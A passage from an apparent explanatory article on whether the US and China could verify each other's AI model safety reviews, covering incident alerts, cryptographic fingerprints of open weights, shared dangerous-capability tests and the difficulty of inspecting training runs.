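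Alerts would reveal little about the quality of a country's reviews. If a country reported no incidents, its models might be safe, or its companies might not be reporting them. Repeated alerts about models that had passed review would be more informative because they would show that the tests were missing something, but that would give governments a reason not to send them. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

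### Could either country verify the other's reviews?

American officials can check some results of Chinese content review by using Chinese chatbots and reading the CAC's list of filings. They can also download a Chinese open-weight model and test its hacking skills, as CAISI has done. None of these checks shows whether a Chinese agency tested the model's hacking skills before its release.

Before an open-weight model is released, the government reviewing it could send the other government its test results and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After the release, the other government could compute the fingerprint of the public file. If the two fingerprints matched, it would know that the results predated the release and referred to the same model, and it could repeat the tests. No public account suggests that the two governments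 have discussed such an exchange.

It would work badly for the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so Chinese officials would have no file to compare with the fingerprint. They could use such a model only as customers do, with its filters on, and companies change their online models without notice. The NSA would also have to reveal at least some of its questions, which it classifies partly to keep them from countries like China.

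Washington could verify more about Chinese models than Beijing could about American ones, because Chinese companies publish more of their weights. Beijing might reasonably refuse an agreement that left it less able to verify. Shared tests for a few dangers that both governments fear, such as help with biological weapons, would be easier to negotiate than access to each other's reviews. Each government could run these tests on its own country's models and compare methods without handing over a model or its secret cyber tests, though it would have to trust the other's results.

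Checking training runs would be even harder. An inspector would need access to data centres, records of computation and probably the code. In some cases, these would be in a third country where a Chinese company rents its chips.
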